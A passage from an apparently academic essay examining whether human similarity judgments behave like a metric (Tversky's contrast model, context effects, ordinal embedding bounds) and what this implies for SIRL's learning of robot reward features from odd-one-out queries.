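Context effects can be larger when a new item suggests a different basis for comparison. Medin and colleagues had 63 students rate the similarity of words from 1 to 9, with either one pair or two pairs in view. With one pair in view, sunrise and sunset got 4.6, and sunrise and sunbeam got 5.2. With both in view, they got 6.4 and 5.7, so the order reversed. Medin and colleagues think that opposites in isolation draw attention to the one way they differ, and that a third word brings out everything they share. But reversals were rare, occurring in two of the eight sets with opposites and two of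 the 30 sets with metaphorical pairs such as skin and bark.

A third option can also make people more likely to choose an option that resembles it. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022) showed 210 people online a target spiral and asked which of three other spirals was most similar to it. Two of the three were equally far from the target in size, one smaller and one larger. The third varied across trials, and each person made 64 choices. The sizes rose in steps of 10%.

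In trials where the two fixed options were four steps from the target, adding a third spiral two to four steps from the target led people to choose the fixed option on the other side more often, as Tversky's principle and vote-splitting both predict. When the third spiral was six to eight steps away, and therefore clearly a worse match than the fixed option on its side, people chose that fixed option more often. This is an attraction effect, which researchers had already found in consumer choice, where a slightly inferior product can make the one it resembles more appealing.

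In the first experiment, the third spiral always appeared in the middle, which may have affected people's choices. Yearsley and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with another 210 people, using vertical lines in random positions. The same reversal appeared when the third line was longer than the target but not when it was shorter, possibly because people generally tended to choose shorter lines.

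Vote-splitting cannot produce an attraction effect, since a third option can only take votes from the other two. Yearsley and colleagues propose that two opposing effects may partly cancel each other out, which would explain why the diagnosticity effect is so hard to reproduce. This is plausible, but they did not test it on countries or faces. Because people chose one option instead of ranking them, the apparent diagnosticity effect may still be vote-splitting.

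### The range of items in a session

Items can influence a similarity judgment even when they are no longer in view. Tversky argued that people disregard a feature shared by every item in a session because it doesn't help them tell the items apart. Adding items that lack the feature makes it useful, and the items that share it then seem more alike. He called this the extension effect.

Goldstone and colleagues cite an example from Sjöberg, who found that a falcon and a chicken seemed more similar when the items, mostly birds, included a wasp instead of a sparrow. But this may only reflect how people use a rating scale. If they try to keep their average rating about the same, adding very dissimilar pairs pushes all the other ratings up. Parducci's theory of rating scales predicts this kind of shift, in which the same pair might get a 7 among dissimilar pairs and a 3 among similar ones, but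 the order of the pairs stays the same.

Tversky designed an experiment to rule this out. Groups of 30 to 36 people rated the similarity of eight pairs of neighboring countries on a 20-point scale. Some groups rated only European pairs, some only American pairs, and some four of each. Even the mixed lists paired only countries on the same continent, so they contained no especially dissimilar pairs. Average similarity was still higher in the mixed lists, as expected if sharing a continent adds to similarity only when the list includes both continents. The evidence is thin, though, because with 16 pairs of countries the difference reaches the usual 5% significance level only on a one-sided test.

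### Similarity or difference

People may choose the same pair whether they are asked which of two pairs is more similar or which is more different. Tversky tested this with 20 sets, each containing a pair of countries his participants knew well and a pair they knew less well. Thirty people chose the more similar pair in each set, and another 30 chose the more different pair. If the two questions were exact opposites, the percentages of each group choosing the well-known pair would add up to 100. On average they added up to 113.5. For example, 67% of the first group judged West and East Germany to be more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% of the second group judged them to be more different.

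The contrast model allows one pair to be judged both more similar and more different than another if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. Suppose a well-known pair has ten shared and eight distinctive features, an obscure pair has four shared and three distinctive, and all the features are equally salient. If people judge similarity by counting shared features double and subtracting the distinctive ones, the well-known pair scores 20 − 8 = 12 and the obscure pair 8 − 3 = 5. If they judge difference by counting the distinctive features and subtracting half the shared ones, the well-known pair scores 8 − 5 = 3 and the obscure pair 3 − 2 = 1, so the well-known pair scores higher on both judgments.

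If both judgments depended on the same fixed distance, the pair judged more similar could not also be judged more different. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1990), in *Similarity Involving Attributes and Relations*, also concluded that the two judgments are not inverses. For most purposes, though, they are close to inverses. When Tversky had people rate 21 pairs of countries for similarity and for difference, the ratings correlated at −0.98. The sets that gave 113.5 contrasted pairs that people knew well with much less familiar pairs, which is where the discrepancy should be largest.

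### Different weights or different features?

These effects are open to a mild and a severe reading. In the mild reading, people describe items by a fixed set of features, and context only changes how much each feature counts. The squared distance between items a and b in context c is then

d(a, b; c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) (φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b))²

where φᵢ(a) is the value of feature i for item a, and wᵢ(c) is the weight of that feature in the context. In the severe reading, context changes the features themselves. A feature may enter the comparison only in some contexts, or the same item may have a different value on it.

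The difference matters because SIRL's embedding gives a trajectory the same coordinates whatever else is in the query. In the mild reading, those coordinates can be right in every context, even though their importance varies. In the severe reading, no single set of coordinates describes the trajectory as people see it. For example, when a laptop and a glass stand side by side, people may see a path that curves around both as avoiding the laptop when they compare it with one path, and as avoiding the glass when they compare it with another.

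An experiment by Goldstone and colleagues shows how much changing weights can explain. They used anchored queries, in which people choose which of two items is more similar to a fixed standard. The items were wedge-like shapes that varied in size, color and angle. Shape A differed from the standard by one step in size, two in color and three in angle. For B the differences were two, three and one, and for C three, one and two. With equal weights, all three shapes are at a squared distance of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 from the standard. Now suppose people double the weight of whichever feature distinguishes the two options most.

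| Options shown | Feature with double weight | Squared distances from the standard | More similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Angle | A 23, B 15 | B |
| B and C | Color | B 23, C 15 | C |
| C and A | Size | C 23, A 15 | A |

The choices form a cycle, which is impossible if each shape has one fixed distance from the standard. Of the 58 participants, 25 showed this pattern. Eight showed the opposite cycle, about as many as random choices would produce. But the effect appeared only because the computer had first adjusted the shapes until the three features mattered about equally to each person. Goldstone and colleagues found no cycles in pilot tests without this adjustment. When one feature clearly matters most, a modest change in weights will not reverse the choice.

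Another of their experiments is harder to assign to either reading. Two figures, A and B, had lines of the same thickness but pointed in different directions. Figure C was the same as B except for a slightly thicker line, so it differed from A in both direction and thickness. When people saw all three figures together, they rated A and B as more similar than A and C, by 274 to 224 on a 550-point scale. When they saw each pair separately, the ratings were almost equal, at 265 and 259. Control figures whose features were all easy to notice did not show this change. People seem to have ignored line thickness until it varied.

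This looks like a feature entering the comparison, which fits the severe reading. In the formula, thickness adds nothing to the distance between A and B, whatever its weight, and can only increase the distance between A and C. But the mild reading can still explain the result if people have limited attention to divide among features. When thickness starts to vary, they shift weight from direction to thickness, so the large difference in direction counts for less.

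The best evidence for the severe reading comes from Medin and colleagues, who made drawings that people could interpret in two ways. One was a comb-like figure with three clear prongs and a bump at the end that could be a fourth. Each of 24 students saw it next to a figure with either three or four prongs, and listed what the two had in common and how they differed. Students tended to give the ambiguous figure as many prongs as its partner. Across the ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions per set agreed with the partner and 4.86 did not. Agreement was still more frequent when students listed differences, by 7.20 to 4.76, so looking for things in common does not fully explain the effect. For example, when the partner had four prongs, students would list as a difference that one of the ambiguous figure's four prongs was warped.

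No change of weights can turn three prongs into four. But the students only described the drawings and did not judge how similar they were, so we don't know how much a different interpretation would have changed their similarity judgments. The result also depended on the drawings being ambiguous. For four sets of unambiguous drawings, the pattern reversed, and people mostly mentioned features that set a figure apart from its partner. The mild reading allows for this change of emphasis. The severe reading therefore has good support for items that people can see in more than one way, but little support for other items.

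Changing weights cannot explain the attraction effect with spirals, either. The spirals differed only in size, so a new weight would multiply all the squared distances by the same number and leave their order unchanged. Yearsley and colleagues had already pointed out in 2015 that when only one feature varies, a context effect cannot be explained by new diagnostic features emerging. The severe reading also helps little here, because people have no obvious second feature to notice. The effect more likely arises when people compare the options with one another, and Yearsley and colleagues fitted it with a model in which thinking of the third item can help or hinder the comparison with the target.

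## Which violations show up in answers to three-way similarity queries?

An odd-one-out answer contains much less information than a rating. It shows that the two remaining items are more similar to each other than either is to the odd one, but not by how much, and it does not rank the other two pairs against each other. Most of the violations that psychologists have found in ratings and confusions therefore cannot appear in such data. Violations caused by context can appear, but only if the queries overlap.

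Violations of minimality cannot show up in answers to a query with three different trajectories, because the person answering never compares a trajectory with itself. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, points out that data such as Rothkopf's Morse code confusions often violate minimality, because people recognize some pairs of identical signals as identical more reliably than others.

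### Asymmetry

When people are asked "Which two of these are most similar?", neither item in a pair is the subject or the referent of the comparison, so even Tversky's model predicts symmetric similarity, however much the items differ in salience.

The presentation could still introduce a direction. If three trajectories play one after another, people may compare each with the next, as Tversky inferred for the Morse signals. Shuffling the order balances this out, because the average of the two directions in the contrast model is symmetric:

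½(S(a, b) + S(b, a)) = θf(A ∩ B) − ½(α + β)(f(A − B) + f(B − A))

What remains of the asymmetry looks like noise, since a person may answer the same query differently when the order changes.

Victor and colleagues tested symmetry on real odd-one-out answers. Three people saw gray disks with black or white surrounds, three at a time, and picked the one whose brightness differed most from the others. There were 16 stimuli, and each person judged all 560 triplets eight times. The answers were compatible with symmetry, but this result was practically guaranteed. Within a triplet, symmetry fails if a is more similar to b than to c, b is more similar to c than to a, and c is more similar to a than to b. To show this in odd-one-out data, a person would have to pair a with b (by picking c as the odd one out) more often than a with c, b with c more often than a with b, and a with c more often than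 b with c. The first and third conditions imply that the person pairs a with b more often than b with c, which contradicts the second, so no set of answers could have shown the violation.

This violation was mostly absent from two experiments that could have shown it. In the same group's texture experiment, people ranked items against a reference. In the other experiment, two people ranked 24 photographs of faces.

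### The triangle inequality

As with ratings, adding a large enough constant to every dissimilarity removes any violation of the triangle inequality. For example, adding 5 to dissimilarities of 2, 2 and 9 gives 7, 7 and 14, and both sets lead to the same odd-one-out answers. For a larger set of items, the constant must be at least as large as the worst violation in any triplet. Ratings still allow a test if one assumes a law that fixes their scale, as Shepard's does, but odd-one-out answers have no scale for such a law to fix.

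Victor and colleagues give another conversion that always works. It replaces every positive dissimilarity u with 1 + u/(1 + u). All the new values lie between 1 and 2, so any two of them add up to more than the third.

Corter objects that the constant added to make dissimilarities satisfy the triangle inequality may have to be very large compared with the observed dissimilarities, which makes the inequality psychologically implausible. This is a fair objection to the theory that people judge similarity by mental distances, but it matters less for a network that is trained only on people's answers.

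The coincidence effect, however, can show up in odd-one-out answers. In the plant drawings example, a and b differ only in their pots, b and c differ only in their leaves, and e is medium in both. If a person picks a and b as the most similar pair from a, b and e, and picks b and c from b, c and e, the two answers contradict the triangle inequality and segmental additivity taken together. A curved embedding can still fit both answers.

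Distances can form a metric and still not fit an embedding, because an embedding's distances are Euclidean. Suppose three items are each at distance 1 from a fourth and at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but in a Euclidean space the fourth item would have to be at the midpoint of all three sides of a triangle, which is impossible.

Adding a constant solves this problem too. For any n items with symmetric dissimilarities, a large enough constant turns the dissimilarities into squared Euclidean distances between points in at most n − 1 dimensions. A short proof uses a formula that also appears in work by Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*. Write the dissimilarities into an n × n matrix D with zeros on the diagonal, and compute

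G = −½VDV, where V = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones, so V subtracts the average of a list of n numbers from each number in it. D contains the squared distances between points exactly when G has no negative eigenvalues, and those points need as many dimensions as G has positive eigenvalues. Adding c to every off-diagonal entry of D changes G into G + (c/2)V. V leaves any list that sums to zero unchanged, and such lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions. The n − 1 eigenvalues of G on this space therefore all rise by c/2, and a large enough c makes none of them negative.

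For the dissimilarities 2, 2 and 9, these eigenvalues are 4.5 and −1/6, so adding 1/3 to each dissimilarity is enough. This gives 2⅓, 2⅓ and 9⅓, the squared distances between three equally spaced points on a line. The constant is much smaller than the 5 needed to satisfy the triangle inequality, because squared distances can violate that inequality. For example, the points 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances 1, 1 and 4. SIRL compares squared distances, so it can represent some violations directly.

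Adding a constant to every distance has two drawbacks. First, the number of dimensions it may require grows with the number of items. SIRL's embedding for its larger environment has only six dimensions, and the theorem guarantees that six can fit any consistent set of answers only for up to seven trajectories. Second, a large constant makes all the distances nearly equal. For example, adding 100 to distances of 2, 2 and 9 gives 102, 102 and 109. An embedding with such distances reproduces every answer, but it hardly distinguishes very similar trajectories from those with little in common.

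### Too few dimensions

*Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) defines the ordinal dimension of a set of items as the smallest number of Euclidean dimensions that preserves every comparison between distances. An embedding with fewer dimensions must get some comparisons wrong, even when people's judgments are perfectly consistent. For example, a thousand points in six dimensions have 6,000 coordinates but form 499,500 pairs, so most orderings of the pairs by distance cannot be represented.

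The number of items that share a nearest neighbor gives a simple test. In the plane, at most five points can have the same nearest neighbor if there are no ties. Suppose that a and b both have c as their nearest neighbor. Then the side from a to b is the longest in the triangle abc, so the angle opposite it, at c, is greater than 60°. Six such neighbors would need six angles of more than 60° around c, but a full circle has only 360°. On a line the limit is two, and in three dimensions it is twelve.

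Tversky and Hutchinson applied tests of this kind to existing similarity data in 1986 and found that many sets of concepts exceeded the limits for low-dimensional spaces. According to Victor and colleagues' summary, tree-like models did better than low-dimensional geometric ones for categories such as furniture and musical instruments, but not for lights, shapes and tones. A set may include an item that resembles all the others, such as the word "furniture" among the names of chairs and tables.

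In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman turn the idea into a statistic. They count how many items have each item as their nearest neighbor, then average the squared counts. The average count is always 1, because every item has one nearest neighbor. If one of seven items is the nearest neighbor of the other six, the counts are 6, 1 and five zeros, and the average square is 37/7, or about 5.3. If each item is the nearest neighbor of exactly one other, the average square is 1.

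Robot trajectories could plausibly have such a center. Suppose one trajectory takes the direct path, and six others each depart from it in one way, such as tilting the cup or passing close to a person. Each of the six differs from the direct path in one feature and from the others in two, so the direct path is the nearest neighbor of all six. A two-dimensional embedding cannot represent this, but a six-dimensional one can represent it exactly, with one dimension for each departure. Exceeding the limit is therefore a sign that the embedding has too few dimensions, which is easier to fix than a problem with using distance to model similarity.

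Odd-one-out answers only partly reveal such a center. If a person sees c with its neighbors a and b, and picks a and c as the most similar pair, we don't learn whether b is closer to c or to a. Points on a line at distances 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 from c would also put c in the chosen pair in every query that includes it. Repeating the query helps, because b is probably closer to c if people pick bc more often than ab. An anchored query with b as the reference would show directly which of the two is closer to b.

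### Cycles caused by context

Context can produce answers that no embedding fits, whatever its dimension. Take four items and four queries:

- From a, b and c, a person picks ab.
- From b, c and d, the person picks bc.
- From c, d and a, the person picks cd.
- From d, a and b, the person picks da.

Answers about four items a, b, c and d can form a cycle in which ab is less dissimilar than bc, bc than cd, cd than da, and da than ab. The dissimilarity of ab would then have to be smaller than itself. Adding a constant to every dissimilarity does not remove the contradiction, because it leaves their order unchanged. Victor and colleagues describe such cycles to show that checking triplets one by one is not enough, since each triplet is consistent on its own. They did not look for cycles in their own data, although their 16 disks form 1,820 sets of four.

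In a made-up example, four trajectories have values of 0, 1 or 2 on four features.

| Trajectory | Distance from laptop | Height | Tilt | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each neighboring pair in the cycle has the same value on exactly one feature. For example, a and b pass equally close to the laptop, and b and c stay at the same height. With equal weights, the squared distance is 6 for all four neighboring pairs and 10 for the pairs ac and bd.

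Now suppose people give double weight to the feature on which two items match and the third differs most, an assumption based on Tversky's diagnosticity principle. In the first query, distance from the laptop gets double weight because a and b match on it and c differs by 2, while b and c match on height and a differs by only 1.

| Items shown | Feature with double weight | Squared distances | Pair picked |
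|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Distance from laptop | ab 6, bc 10, ac 14 | ab |
| b, c, d | Height | bc 6, cd 10, bd 14 | bc |
| c, d, a | Tilt | cd 6, da 10, ac 14 | cd |
| d, a, b | Distance from person | da 6, ab 10, bd 14 | da |

The person uses the same four features throughout, and only their weights change. Even under this mild reading of context effects, the answers are impossible to fit. SIRL's loss on these four answers cannot fall below 4α, where α is the margin. The network can reach this minimum by placing the trajectories at the corners of a large square, with all neighboring pairs equally far apart. This is a sensible compromise here because the pairs are equally similar when the weights are equal.

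The example works only because the neighboring pairs start out equally similar. If a and b were much more alike than the other pairs, doubling one weight would not make the person pick da over ab. Goldstone and colleagues likewise found cyclic choices only after adjusting their shapes so that each feature mattered about equally. Cycles should therefore be most common in queries where the pairs are almost equally similar, which is also where a wrong answer does the least damage.

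Asymmetry of the kind Tversky described cannot produce this cycle. Suppose people do take each item in turn as the subject. The answers then require b to be more similar to a than to c, c to b than to d, d to c than to a, and a to d than to b. If we add up these four inequalities, both sides contain the same four pairs, but in opposite directions. According to the contrast model with additive salience, the two sums differ by

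(α − β)(f(A) − f(B) + f(B) − f(C) + f(C) − f(D) + f(D) − f(A)) = 0

where α and β are the model's weights. One sum would have to be larger than the other, but they are equal. A reliable cycle is therefore evidence of a context effect.

A single cycle is not reliable evidence of inconsistent similarities, though. Someone who finds ab slightly more similar than bc, bc than cd, and cd than da has consistent similarities, but mistakenly picking da from a, b and d completes the cycle. Three answers can also be contradictory. Picking ab from a, b and c, ac from a, c and d, and ad from a, b and d implies that ab is more similar than ac, ac than ad, and ad than ab. Of the 81 possible combinations of answers to the four queries about four items, 30 are contradictory, so someone answering at random would contradict themselves 37% of the time.

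Repeating the same four queries with the positions shuffled can show whether a cycle comes from noise or from context. If the person has fixed similarities and slips 30% of the time on the last query, choosing da instead of ab, the majority answer is wrong about 10% of the time over nine repetitions and about 2% over 25. A cycle caused by noise therefore tends to disappear with repetition, while one caused by context becomes clearer. In simulations of their triplet-level tests, Victor and colleagues found that two repetitions per comparison were sometimes enough, but subtle violations could require eight or more.

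The repetitions should come from the same person. Suppose four people each have consistent similarities, with the neighboring pairs in the following orders from most to least similar:

1. ab, bc, cd, da
2. bc, cd, da, ab
3. cd, da, ab, bc
4. da, ab, bc, cd

If all four people find ac and bd less similar than any of these pairs, three of them give the cyclic answer to each query. The majority answers are then cyclic even though no individual's judgments are, and asking the same people again will not change that. This matters for SIRL because its user study pooled similarity answers from different people.

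Ordinary training data would rarely show a cycle. If no pair of items appears in more than one query, some symmetric dissimilarity fits every possible set of answers, because each answer concerns different pairs. A thousand trajectories form about 166 million triplets, so a few hundred random queries will almost never include all four triplets that can be formed from the same four trajectories. Context effects may still influence the answers, but the network can fit them as if they were real differences in similarity.

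### What can be recovered from noisy answers

Ordinal embedding is the problem of finding points whose distances agree with comparisons such as "b is more similar to a than c is". Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that, without noise and under mild conditions, an embedding that preserves the order of all the distances must place every item close to its correct position if there are enough items. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) summarizes this result and adds that, with finitely many items, the points can still move slightly without changing the order. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole embedding also preserves the order. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) establishes uniqueness for large numbers of items from comparisons among three items,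 which are closer to what a similarity query provides.

Human answers contain errors, and *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) left open how many a method can tolerate. Jain and colleagues partly answered this for errors that are independent of one another. They show that for n items in d dimensions, the number of comparisons has to grow roughly like dn log n for the fitted embedding to predict new answers almost as well as the best embedding of the same kind. For 100 items in six dimensions, dn log n is about 2,800, compared with 485,100 possible comparisons. The bound also contains constant factors, so 2,800 is not a recommended sample size. The gap in prediction quality between the two embeddings shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

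Recovering the positions requires a stronger assumption. Jain and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer depends, through a known formula, on the difference between two squared distances. These differences can then be estimated from the answer frequencies, but adding a constant to all the squared distances, as in the repair of the triangle inequality, leaves the differences unchanged. Jain and colleagues prove that the constant is determined if the true points lie in d dimensions and there are more than d + 2 items. Many eigenvalues of G are then zero. Adding a constant makes them positive, so the points need more dimensions, and subtracting one makes them negative, so no points have those distances. Jain and colleagues' estimate converges to the true configuration as the number of comparisons grows.

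The method thus assumes the triangle inequality, and a good recovery does not confirm that it holds. The guarantees also apply only approximately to SIRL, because Jain and colleagues assume anchored comparisons drawn at random, whereas an odd-one-out answer supplies two comparisons and determines which two they are.

Context effects violate the assumption of independent errors more seriously. If a third trajectory makes people attend to tilt, it will tend to do so every time they see that query. Collecting more answers reduces the random errors but not this systematic error. The prediction guarantee still holds because it only compares the fitted embedding with the best one available. In a stable four-item cycle, however, even the best embedding gets at least one of the four answers wrong.

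## Does a reward need a metric or only the right features?

The evidence against metric models of similarity suggests a simple objection to SIRL:

1. SIRL treats dissimilarity as a distance between feature vectors.
2. Human similarity does not behave like a distance.
3. Therefore, the features that SIRL learns are not the features people use.

The first premise describes the loss function of Bobu and colleagues, and the second is Tversky's view, though neither source draws the conclusion. The premises do not establish it, because a reward depends on the features of a behavior, not on its distance from other behaviors. A better objection is that similarity judgments may give important features too little weight, even when the judgments satisfy every axiom of a metric.

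### Testing the argument

SIRL treats dissimilarity as a distance, but it assumes less than the first premise suggests, because its training data record only which of three pairs a person found most similar. Any theory of similarity that predicts the same choices also predicts the same training data, whether or not it involves distances.

The second premise is too broad. Of the violations psychologists have found, only context effects can produce odd-one-out answers that no embedding of any dimension can fit.

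Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a model that is wrong about similarity must also be wrong about features. Two theories can agree on the features of every trajectory and disagree only about how people combine those features into a similarity judgment, so a researcher who fits the wrong theory may still recover the right features.

### What a reward needs

Features are sufficient for a reward R if any two trajectories with the same feature values have the same reward:

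if φ(a) = φ(b), then R(a) = R(b)

The reward R must be a function of the features φ. This condition requires φ to map trajectories with different rewards to different points, but it does not otherwise constrain the distances between points.

Suppose a reward depends only on a mug's distance from a laptop, x, and its tilt, y. The embedding (x, y) is then sufficient, but so is (x³, y/100). Take three trajectories with (x, y) values of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3). In the first embedding, the squared distance from the first trajectory is 1 to the second and 9 to the third. In the other embedding, these distances are 49 and 0.0009. The first trajectory is therefore closer to the second in one embedding and closer to the third in the other, but a reward model can recover x and y from either embedding.

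Bobu and colleagues test their simulated embeddings by freezing each one and measuring how well a linear regression on its coordinates predicts the four true features. The regression can undo any rotation or stretching, so an embedding can score well even if its distances are quite inaccurate. SIRL's reward network could also undo a curve such as x³, which the linear regression cannot.

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, though, because a trajectory's raw states are sufficient too. A useful embedding also has to leave out what doesn't matter and make the reward a simple function of the rest.

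Distances become relevant here, because reward models usually assume that nearby trajectories have similar rewards. For a linear reward with weight vector r, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|R(a) − R(b)| ≤ ‖r‖ ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖

If training keeps the weights small, two trajectories that are close together cannot receive very different rewards. Inaccurate distances can therefore make a reward harder to learn. More preference answers can make up for inaccurate distances, but not for a missing feature.

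### The features in Tversky's theory

Tversky rejected distances, but his contrast model still describes every item by its features. If salience adds up, the salience of the features that only a has is f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and likewise for b. Substituting both into the contrast model gives

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

Tversky published this formula for α = β = 1, and the same substitution yields the general version. Now let xᵢ(a) be 1 if item a has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the feature's salience. The salience of the shared features is then

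f(A ∩ B) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(a)xᵢ(b)

The shared-features term in Tversky's model is a weighted inner product of two binary feature vectors, and Navarro and Lee write shared features the same way in *Commonalities and Distinctions in Featural Stimulus Representations*. Similarity in Tversky's model is therefore an inner product plus a separate term for each item.

One more rearrangement shows how this relates to distance. Let D(a, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b))², which is a weighted squared Euclidean distance and also the total salience of the features on which the items differ. Then

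S(a, b) = −½(θ + α + β)D(a, b) + ½(θ + β − α)f(A) + ½(θ + α − β)f(B)

When θ = 0 and α = β, both item terms vanish and similarity is −αD(a, b), which is the kind of similarity SIRL's loss assumes.

In the earlier example of the toy train and the real train, D is 3, and the saliences are 3 for the toy and 6 for the real train. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the formula reproduces the earlier results:

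S(toy, real) = −3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 2.4

S(real, toy) = −3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.6

Distance is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the item terms. Even if human similarity judgments were as asymmetric as Tversky believed, people could still be comparing items by features that an embedding can represent.

Most robot features are quantities, such as height, rather than properties that a trajectory either has or lacks. Tversky handles loudness by giving each tone all the features of the quieter tones plus more. Height could work the same way, with features such as "above 10 cm" and "above 20 cm". Two trajectories three steps apart would then differ on three features, so their squared distance would be 3, instead of the 9 that a single height coordinate would give. An exact embedding needs a coordinate for every step, and increasing heights follow a bent path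 through the embedding. Height is still easy to recover because it is a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Researchers have recovered recognizable features from similarity data. Tversky describes Shepard and Arabie's analysis of people's judgments of how similar the numbers 0 to 9 are to each other. They used a program to look for groups of numbers with something in common, and 19 groups explained 95% of the variance. The group with the most weight was 2, 4 and 8, the powers of two. Other groups included the multiples of three and the odd numbers.

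Navarro and Lee used a task closer to SIRL's. Sixteen students saw the names of four countries at a time and picked the two most similar. The queries covered all 1,820 possible sets of four from 16 countries, so each pair of countries appeared 91 times. Navarro and Lee measured a pair's similarity as the proportion of times students chose it, with a small statistical correction, and fitted four models.

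| Model | Features found | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features only | 7 | 78.1% |
| Distinctive features only | 5 | 71.0% |
| Tversky's contrast model | 6 | 80.8% |
| Each feature either shared or distinctive | 7 | 81.2% |

The model with only distinctive features is equivalent to the squared distance D. Three of its features divided countries in intuitive ways: developed from developing, Asian from the rest, and African and Middle Eastern from the rest. Its other two features had no clear interpretation. The features in the other models were easier to interpret and included groups for western Europe and southern Africa. The models differ in complexity, so their fits are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that a model based only on distance can recover some real features along with some artificial ones.

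### When salience becomes a feature

Navarro and Lee's best version of the contrast model gave shared features a weight of 0.7 and each item's distinctive features a weight of 0.15. For such judgments θ is clearly not zero, and the item terms remain even when similarity is symmetric:

S(a, b) = −(α + ½θ)D(a, b) + ½θ(f(A) + f(B))

An item with many salient features is therefore more similar to everything else than its distances imply. Suppose trajectory a has one salient feature, b has the same one and two more, and c has all three of b's and three more. With θ = 2, α = β = 1 and a salience of 1 for every feature:

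| Pair | Squared distance D | Similarity S |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 0 |
| b and c | 3 | 3 |
| a and c | 5 | −3 |

A person who judges by S picks b and c as the most similar pair, although a and b differ in fewer features.

An embedding can still fit this answer. Tversky cites an unpublished result by Sattath that any symmetric contrast model with additive salience equals a constant minus a measure of distinctive features alone. One way to construct such a measure is to double the weights of the existing features and give each trajectory a private feature. In the example, private features with weights of 5 for a, 3 for b and 0 for c produce squared distances of 12, 9 and 15. Subtracting these from 12 gives the similarities in the table.

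These private features encode only how salient each trajectory is overall, not anything the trajectory does. A network with six coordinates cannot give every trajectory a private feature, but it could approximate these features by moving salient trajectories toward the center of the embedding and plain ones outward. Distance from the center would then become a spurious feature.

If the most conspicuous trajectories in a small set of preference queries also pass close to a laptop, the reward model may learn to penalize conspicuous movements. It would then score a conspicuous but harmless movement too low and an inconspicuous path over the keyboard too high.

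Countries may be a poor guide to how large θ is for robot movements. Gati and Tversky describe a way to measure θ in *Weighting common and distinctive features in perceptual and conceptual judgments*. They add the same component, such as a pair of glasses, to both of two drawn faces or to only one. The change in similarity in each case shows how much the component counts as a shared feature and as a distinctive one.

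### Features that count for little

A feature that matters a great deal to a reward can have almost no effect on similarity judgments. Tversky found a similar mismatch between how often people mention a feature and how much it affects similarity. In his vehicle experiment, the features people listed predicted similarity with a correlation of 0.72 when he counted them, and 0.87 when he weighted each one by how many people had mentioned it. When he instead estimated the weights from the similarity ratings themselves, the correlation rose to 0.94. He notes that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on similarity.

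Suppose a feature φᵢ has weight w in similarity judgments, so that it contributes w(φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b))² to the squared distance between a and b. An embedding that reproduces the judgments then contains the coordinate √w φᵢ. If the reward gives φᵢ a weight of r, the reward model needs a weight of r/√w on that coordinate.

Many training methods add an L2 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, to discourage large weights. For this coordinate, the penalty is

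λ(r/√w)² = λr²/w

The penalty is 1/w times as strong as for a feature with a similarity weight of 1. If w = 0.04, the coordinate is a fifth of its original size, so its weight in the reward model must be five times as large, and the penalty is 25 times as strong.

In the simplest case, a linear regression with n training examples and uncorrelated features of variance 1, the model learns this fraction of the true reward weight:

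1 / (1 + λ/(nw))

With λ = 10 and 100 examples, the model learns 91% of the true weight if w = 1, but only 29% if w = 0.04. With 1,000 examples, it learns 99% and 80%, respectively. Preference learning uses a different loss, so these numbers are only a guide. SIRL's published preference loss has no L2 penalty, although stopping training early can have a similar effect.

More preference data can therefore correct for a low weight, as can rescaling the embedding's coordinates before learning the reward. Rescaling works less well if the embedding is inaccurate, because it enlarges the errors too. For example, if the feature varies by 0.2 across trajectories and the embedding's random errors are about that size, they will still be about as large as the variation after rescaling. If the weight w is zero, the feature isn't in the embedding at all, and neither remedy helps.

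The low weight also makes the feature harder to learn from similarity answers. With w = 0.04, a difference of 1 in the feature adds only 0.04 to the squared distance, so it can affect a person's choice only when the two pairs are otherwise almost equally similar.

People may also give more weight to whatever matters for the task they have in mind. Bobu and colleagues found that their participants had trouble trading off features, and infer that similarity queries might not be "entirely preference-agnostic". Someone thinking about spills might give tilt a lot of weight and noise almost none. The resulting embedding would be least useful for the tasks that person wasn't thinking about.

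### A perfect metric is not enough

A method could have all of these problems even if human similarity were a perfect metric. Suppose a robot carries a mug across a table along three paths:

- Path a stays clear of the laptop.
- Path b is the same as a except that it passes over the keyboard.
- Path c stays clear of the laptop, but curves gently to the left and ends with the mug's handle turned the other way.

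Path b differs from path a by one hazard, and path c differs from path a by two harmless details. If a person gives all three features equal weight, the squared distances are 1 between a and b, 2 between a and c, and 3 between b and c. Their square roots form a metric. Suppose the reward is 0 for a and c, and −10 for b.

| Pair | Squared distance | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 10 |
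| a and c | 2 | 0 |
| b and c | 3 | 10 |

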